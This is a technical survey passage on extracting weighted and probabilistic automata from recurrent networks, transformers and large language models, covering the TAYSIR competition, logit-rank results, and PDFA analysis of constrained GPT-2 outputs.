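### The TAYSIR competition

In spring 2023, the TAYSIR competition asked participants to replace neural networks that the organisers had trained with simpler models of any kind. The language-modelling track had nine recurrent networks and one eight-layer transformer, all trained on SPiCe or PAutomaC data. Half of the score depended on accuracy, a quarter on memory use and a quarter on running time. More than 40 teams registered, but only seven submitted a model to either track.

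The winning entry, described in *Testing-based Black-box Extraction of Simple Models from RNNs and Transformers* (Muškardin, Tappler and Aichernig, 2023), used automata learning with queries and came first on nine of the ten language-modelling tasks. On seven of the networks, its mean squared error was less than 5% of the error of the organisers' spectral extraction baseline, but on the transformer it was 72%.

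The mean squared errors from the TAYSIR competition are hard to interpret. In the TAYSIR manual, a language model is a function that gives a probability to each whole string, and most strings have tiny probabilities. If every test string has a probability of 0.001, an automaton that gives all of them zero has a mean squared error of only 10⁻⁶. The errors show which method came closer to the network, but not whether the automaton would predict or generate strings as the network does.

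The same problem affects a later test by Baumgartner and Verwer, who applied their string-probability method to the competition's networks in 2024. Their PDFAs have between 10 and 91 states, while the winners' automata have between 55 and 1,412. The PDFAs' mean squared errors range from about 4 × 10⁻¹¹ to 2 × 10⁻⁵. These errors are larger than the winners' on all ten networks, and more than 20 times as large on eight of them. Baumgartner and Verwer nevertheless take the low values as a sign that the small PDFAs model the languages well. Without word error rates or divergences, one cannot tell how much accuracy the PDFAs lose by being smaller.

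A close match can have an uninteresting cause. In another track of the competition, for yes-or-no classifiers, two of the networks had learned to tell enzymes from other proteins. One classified 73% of the test proteins correctly, and every team's model disagreed with it on at least 32% of strings. The other classified only 60% correctly, but the winners' model disagreed with it on just 0.8% of strings, perhaps because this network had learned a simpler rule.

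### Newer tests

Most of these experiments used networks with no more than a few million parameters and alphabets of fewer than 70 symbols. The advantage of n-gram models does not necessarily carry over to larger vocabularies. In the broadcast-news experiment in the previous section, even the best practical trigram automaton had more than twice the perplexity of its recurrent network.

Some recent work still uses the smallest benchmarks. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) reports 100% fidelity on all seven Tomita languages, in the accept-or-reject setting. It also extends the languages to sequences of real numbers. In the extended version of the simplest language, a network must accept a sequence if every number lies between 0 and 10. The extracted automata reached 100% fidelity on the extended languages too. These results are more informative, because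 earlier methods had already done well on the original languages.

The organisers of the TAYSIR competition have published a harder benchmark on its website, TAYSIR's *Transformers+RNN*. It includes the competition's networks and data, and several transformers that the competition did not use. Researchers can therefore compare new methods on identical networks, whereas the older results are hard to compare partly because their networks differed. The transformers are small, and tests on large language models need different methods.

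## Can these automata describe transformers and large language models?

Large language models have much bigger vocabularies than the networks in these experiments. OLMo, an open family of language models, uses about 100,000 tokens. A vocabulary of this size makes the tables for spectral extraction far larger and slows down query learning. A PDFA learner has to find the next state for every token at every state, so an automaton with 1,000 states would take at least 100 million queries to learn unless the learner ignored improbable tokens.

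Long contexts can also make an exact automaton impractically large. A model that sees only the last 1,000 tokens is an n-gram model, and some PDFA matches it exactly. But that PDFA may need about 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ states, one for each possible window.

A transformer also has no fixed-size state that could correspond to an automaton's state. Its later predictions depend on the vectors for every token of the prefix, so its memory grows with the prefix's length.

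### Why the Hankel matrix has a high rank

Even with unlimited computing power, an accurate WFA might have to be enormous, because it needs at least as many states as the rank of the Hankel matrix. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, discuss a copying task in which a model writes n random bits and then repeats them. After the first n bits, only one continuation is possible, and it differs for every prefix. The Hankel matrix rows for these 2ⁿ prefixes are therefore linearly independent, so an exact WFA needs at least 2ⁿ states, or more than a million for n = 20.

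Allowing an approximation hardly helps. All 2ⁿ singular values in this part of the table equal 1/2ⁿ, so the absolute errors of a WFA with r states add up to at least 1 − r/2ⁿ. With 1,000 states and n = 20, this bound is about 0.999, so the total variation distance is at least 0.4995.

Ordinary prompts lead to a similar problem. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) point out in *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* that, for several sampled prompts, the continuations a language model generates from one almost never occur after another. The prompts' rows hardly overlap, so no row is close to a combination of the others. This argument concerns long continuations. Many prompts have similar continuations over the next word or two, which is why trigram models and hidden Markov models can still make useful predictions.

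### The extended logit matrix

Golowich and colleagues find much more regularity in the logarithms of the probabilities. They define the centred logit of a token z after a prefix u as

L(z | u) = log p(z | u) − (average of log p(y | u) over all tokens y)

Subtracting the same number from every logit leaves the softmax unchanged, so the softmax of the centred logits still gives the next-token probabilities. The extended logit matrix has a row for each history h and a column for each pair of a future f and a token z. The entry in row h and column (f, z) is L(z | hf), the centred logit of z after h followed by f. The rank of this matrix over all histories and futures is the model's logit rank.

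For the two-source example, one can treat the end symbol as a second token. The centred logit of another a is then half the logarithm of the odds of continuing:

| History | Future ε | Future a | Future aa |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ε** | −0.255 | −0.168 | −0.100 |
| **a** | −0.168 | −0.100 | −0.056 |
| **aa** | −0.100 | −0.056 | −0.029 |

The columns for the end symbol contain the same numbers with the opposite sign. After n a's in total, the entry is

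½ · log( (2ⁿ⁺¹ + 1) / (2ⁿ⁺¹ + 3) )

For n ≥ 1, this equals an infinite sum of nonzero terms proportional to (1/2)ⁿ, (1/4)ⁿ, (1/8)ⁿ and so on. The logit rank is therefore infinite, although the Hankel rank is only 2. The copying task is the opposite case, because its Hankel rank is very high but models of low logit rank can approximate it closely. A PDFA with k states and no zero probabilities has at most k different rows in its logit matrix, so neither rank exceeds k.

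### How fast the singular values fall

Golowich and colleagues computed parts of the matrix for five trained models with between 1 and 7 billion parameters. Four are transformers (OLMo-1b, OLMo-7b, Llama-1b and Gemma-1b), and the fifth, Mamba-1.4b, is a state-space model, a network built around linear memory updates. The main experiments used up to 10,000 histories and 10,000 futures, all excerpts of up to 200 characters from Wikipedia. They also repeated some measurements on scientific papers, code, mathematics and general web text. Histories and futures came from different texts, so most combinations are unnatural passages that change subject halfway.

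The full matrix for 10,000 histories and 10,000 futures would have about 10¹³ entries. The researchers reduced this to about 5 billion by keeping, for each future, only the 50 tokens with the highest probability after that future alone.

The i-th singular value was roughly proportional to 1/i^α. The exponent α was about 0.536 for OLMo-7b, slightly above 1/2 for most other combinations of trained model and text, and about 0.374 for an untrained copy of OLMo-1b.

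The value 1/2 is a threshold because the squared error of the best rank-r approximation is the sum of the squares of the singular values left out, and the sum of 1/i^(2α) over all i is finite only if α is above 1/2. Above the threshold, for any given relative error, a fixed rank is enough however large the matrix becomes. Below it, the rank needed for a small relative error grows in proportion to the size of the matrix, which increases exponentially with the length of the texts.

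An exponent of 0.536 is so close to the threshold of 1/2 that the fixed rank may still be huge. If the power law held exactly for an infinite matrix, about 8,600 dimensions would account for half of the sum of squares, but 90% would require about 44 trillion. These figures, like the fit, leave out the largest singular value. The fitted exponent also tends to fall slightly as the researchers add histories and futures. They expect the same power law to hold at larger scales, but a modest further decline would put the exponent below the threshold. The results are strong evidence that the matrices are far from random, but weaker evidence that a fixed rank is enough for all texts.

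Squared error weights every logit equally, even for very unlikely tokens, so the researchers also measured the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the next-token distributions from the original matrix and from its low-rank approximations, restricted to the 50 tokens. Between ranks 5 and 500, this divergence also followed a power law, and matrices of different sizes gave similar curves.

This low-rank structure appears during training, and the architecture alone does not explain it. With a single future, the rank cannot exceed the length of the vector in the model's last layer, because the logits are a linear function of that vector. But the vector can depend on the history differently for each future, so with many futures the rank could be as high as the number of histories. During OLMo-1b's training, the approximation error dropped sharply early on and then rose slowly.

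The linear relations between histories are also fairly stable. If the row for one history is close to a combination of other rows, the same combination usually still works when the tokens of all the futures are shuffled into nonsense. Different trained models share many of these relations too. This suggests that the relations reflect the histories rather than the particular futures tested.

### Input-switched affine networks

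Models of low logit rank correspond exactly to input-switched affine networks (ISANs), the older recurrent design mentioned earlier. An ISAN keeps a vector x of d numbers. It draws the next token z from softmax(B · x), then replaces x with A(z) · x, where each token has its own matrix A(z). In the time-varying version, the matrices may also depend on the position. Golowich and colleagues prove the correspondence for models that generate sequences of a fixed length T. A time-varying ISAN with d hidden units can generate a distribution over these sequences if and only if, for every t, the logit matrix for histories of length t has rank at most d. An ordinary ISAN can then generate the same distribution with dT hidden units.

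The proof resembles that of the rank theorem for WFAs. Once an ISAN has read a history, the centred logits after any future are a linear function of its hidden vector. The logit matrix is therefore the product of a matrix with d columns and a matrix with d rows, so its rank is at most d. For the other direction, we choose d histories of each length whose rows span those of all histories of that length. If we extend a chosen history by the token z, its new row is a linear combination of the chosen rows for the next length, and the coefficients give the matrix A(z). Centring is necessary because the average score is a linear function of the hidden vector, while the logarithm of the softmax's denominator is not.

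An ISAN updates its vector as a WFA does, but computes probabilities from it differently. In a WFA, the probability of each continuation is a linear function of the vector, up to a common scale, whereas in an ISAN it is a product of softmax outputs, one for each token in the continuation.

The copying task shows how much the softmax adds. An ISAN with n + 1 hidden units can store each of the n bits in its own unit and keep the last unit at 1. To repeat a bit, it gives the symbol 1 a score of C times the stored bit, and the symbol 0 a score of C/2. The correct symbol always scores C/2 higher, so with C = 20 its probability is 0.99995. For 20 bits, this takes 21 hidden units, while a WFA needs more than a million states.

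A language model of low logit rank is simpler than an arbitrary network, but it does not allow the exact calculations that make WFAs useful. The linear equations for the total mass and for the probability of a regular set depend on continuation probabilities being linear in the running vector.

### Learning from logits

Probably no efficient algorithm can learn ISANs from samples alone. A time-varying ISAN with two hidden units can generate random bits followed by the parity of a secret subset of them, with the parity bit sometimes flipped. Cryptographers assume that no efficient algorithm can recover the subset from such samples. In their second paper, Golowich and colleagues let the learner query the logits after any prefix, which some commercial interfaces allow.

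They say a model has ε-approximate logit rank d if matrices of rank d reproduce its centred logits with an average absolute error of at most ε. The average is essentially over histories and futures that the model generates. For each position, their learning algorithm keeps a set of basis histories and a set of test futures. To predict the next token, it looks for a combination of basis histories that matches the current prefix on all the test futures. It then checks such combinations on new futures, and when a combination fails on one, it adds that future to the test set. Each failure adds a new direction in a d-dimensional space, so the number of failures at each position is not much larger than d.

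The algorithm solves for the coefficients at all positions together, with a limit on their size, because updating them one token at a time could make them grow exponentially. Golowich and colleagues prove that it runs in polynomial time and that its output is close to the model in total variation distance if ε is small enough relative to the rank, the vocabulary size and the length of the text.

This condition is demanding because it requires the error ε to fall like 1/d^C, for a large constant C, as the rank d increases. Golowich and colleagues measured the error on OLMo2-1b, using 4,000 histories and 4,000 futures, and found that it fell roughly like 1/d^0.1, so halving it takes about 1,000 times the rank. They say their assumption matches the measurements except for the exponent, but the theorem does not apply when the exponent is this small.

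Golowich and colleagues ran a simplified version of the algorithm on TinyStories-8M, a small transformer that writes children's stories. They obtained a model of rank 4,000 that generates readable text such as "there was a big house, where a family lived in the house". This model is not a compact summary of the transformer, because a model of this rank, written out as an ISAN, could need a matrix with 16 million entries for every token, while the whole transformer has about 8 million parameters.

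### From a one-layer transformer to a WFA

Agarwal and colleagues aim for a WFA directly. As mentioned earlier, they rewrite a one-layer transformer as a recurrent network and apply spectral extraction to it. At position n, the attention step averages the value vectors v₁, …, vₙ with weights proportional to exp(s₁), …, exp(sₙ). The score sᵢ measures how well position i matches the query, a vector that the transformer computes from the token at position n. The recurrent network goes through the positions in order and updates a number g and a vector f:

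gᵢ = log( exp(gᵢ₋₁) + exp(sᵢ) )

fᵢ = fᵢ₋₁ · exp(gᵢ₋₁ − gᵢ) + vᵢ · exp(sᵢ − gᵢ)

The recurrence starts with g₁ = s₁ and f₁ = v₁. The paper defines f as the running weighted sum of the values and divides it by exp(g) at the end. But the update rules make f a weighted average, so the final division normalises it a second time. Suppose two positions have weights 1 and 3 and values 2 and 6. The correct attention output is (1 × 2 + 3 × 6) / 4 = 5. The update rules give f₂ = 2 × 1/4 + 6 × 3/4 = 5, but the final division by 4 changes this to 1.25. Omitting that division corrects the error.

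A more serious problem is that g and f depend on the last query, so the network has to start again for each new prefix. Keeping separate totals for every possible last token solves this for one layer without position information, but a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens then requires 100,000 copies of the state. This solution doesn't work for a deeper transformer, because the queries in its upper layers depend on the whole prefix.

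Spectral extraction uses only the values of strings, so the network does not have to be recurrent. It does depend on those values having a low Hankel rank, which even very simple attention does not guarantee. If all the scores are zero, attention computes a plain average. With the value 1 for a and 0 for b, the output for an a followed by n b's is 1/(n + 1). The Hankel matrix then contains the Hilbert matrix, as in the earlier softsign example, so it has infinite rank. One WFA can compute the number of a's and another can compute the length of the string, but no WFA can compute their ratio.

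The extracted WFA is therefore an approximation for strings up to some length θ. Agarwal and colleagues use every string of up to θ symbols as both a prefix and a suffix, so the Hankel block grows exponentially with θ. It has about 4 million entries for two symbols and θ = 10, and about 10²⁰ for 100,000 tokens and θ = 2. Agarwal and colleagues see this growth as the main barrier, and suggest random sampling and other ways to avoid building the full matrix.

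Their error bound also needs a correction. It limits the WFA's error on each string to the error of the truncated matrix times a factor that depends on the alphabet size, the rank and θ. But small singular values magnify errors, as in the two-source example, so the factor must also depend on the smallest singular value that the extraction keeps.

### PDFAs for restricted outputs

Extraction is much easier when a question concerns only a small part of what a language model can generate. *Analyzing constrained LLM through PDFA-learning* combines the language model with a guide, an automaton that specifies which symbols may come next at each step. The method sets the probabilities of all other symbols to zero and rescales those of the allowed symbols. A top-k rule can restrict the choice further. The PDFA learner then works with the guide's alphabet, which might contain ten digits instead of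 the language model's tens of thousands of tokens.

Zero probabilities need special treatment because the earlier tree-based algorithm may compare two prefixes after any continuation, including impossible ones. Suppose that b can never follow either of two prefixes, which otherwise behave alike. The model still returns a next-token distribution for each prefix followed by b. If these distributions differ, the algorithm creates two states where one would be enough.

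The new algorithm, Omit-Zero, compares prefixes using only continuations that can occur and adds no transitions for impossible symbols. On random PDFAs with about 1,000 states, 10 symbols and mostly zero probabilities, it was about 24 times as fast as the earlier algorithm.

The symbols of the guide may not be single tokens. GPT-2 has one token for "medicine" with a space in front, but splits the word into three tokens when there is no space. The method multiplies the probabilities of the tokens in such a sequence. This detail changed the results of a case study on gender bias. The guide allowed ten fields of study after "The man was trained in" and "The woman was trained in", and a top-2 rule kept the two most likely:

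| | With the space | Without the space |
|---|---|---|
| man | medicine 0.57, engineering 0.43 | art 0.72, math 0.28 |
| woman | medicine 0.65, business 0.35 | art 0.80, engineering 0.20 |

Engineering appears only for the man when the space is included, and only for the woman when it is left out. The version with the space is closer to ordinary English text. The top-2 rule also hides how close the other eight fields came. With only ten fields, one could compute all their probabilities directly with GPT-2, so the automaton adds little here.

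Another case study used a PDFA to generate numbers between 0 and 1. The guide allowed only digits, and the learner used quantisation with κ = 100 and a time limit of 30 seconds. The researchers compared 10,000 numbers from GPT-2 with numbers from the PDFA. The two sets did not differ significantly in value (p-values between 0.49 and 0.86) or length (p = 0.99).

The match was worse when the guide allowed all 994 of GPT-2's numeric tokens and the learner had 300 seconds. The two sources still showed no significant difference when the numbers were sorted into ten bins, which mainly tests the first digit (p = 0.76), but they clearly differed with 20 bins and in the tests of exact values and lengths. Quantisation may be part of the reason, since the average probability of 994 tokens is about 0.001 and most therefore fall into the lowest interval, from 0 to 0.01, where the learner cannot distinguish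 them.

A different equivalence relation may suit other purposes better. Carrasco and colleagues prove that two distributions are equivalent under the top-r relation exactly when their word error rate, extended to the r most likely tokens, is zero. A PDFA learned with this relation therefore suits predicting which tokens rank highest, but not reproducing a distribution by sampling.

One can also use an automaton without extracting it from the model. *Transducing Language Models* (Snæbjarnarson, Kiegeland et al., 2026) leaves the network unchanged and attaches a finite-state transducer that converts its output, for example from tokens to bytes or from DNA to amino acids. If the transducer converts text to lower case, the probability that the result begins with "ab" is the total probability that the original begins with "AB", "Ab", "aB" or "ab". The number of terms doubles with every letter,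 so the paper also offers an approximation that drops improbable candidates. The method gives next-symbol probabilities for the converted text, but each one requires running the full network, and there is no small model to inspect.
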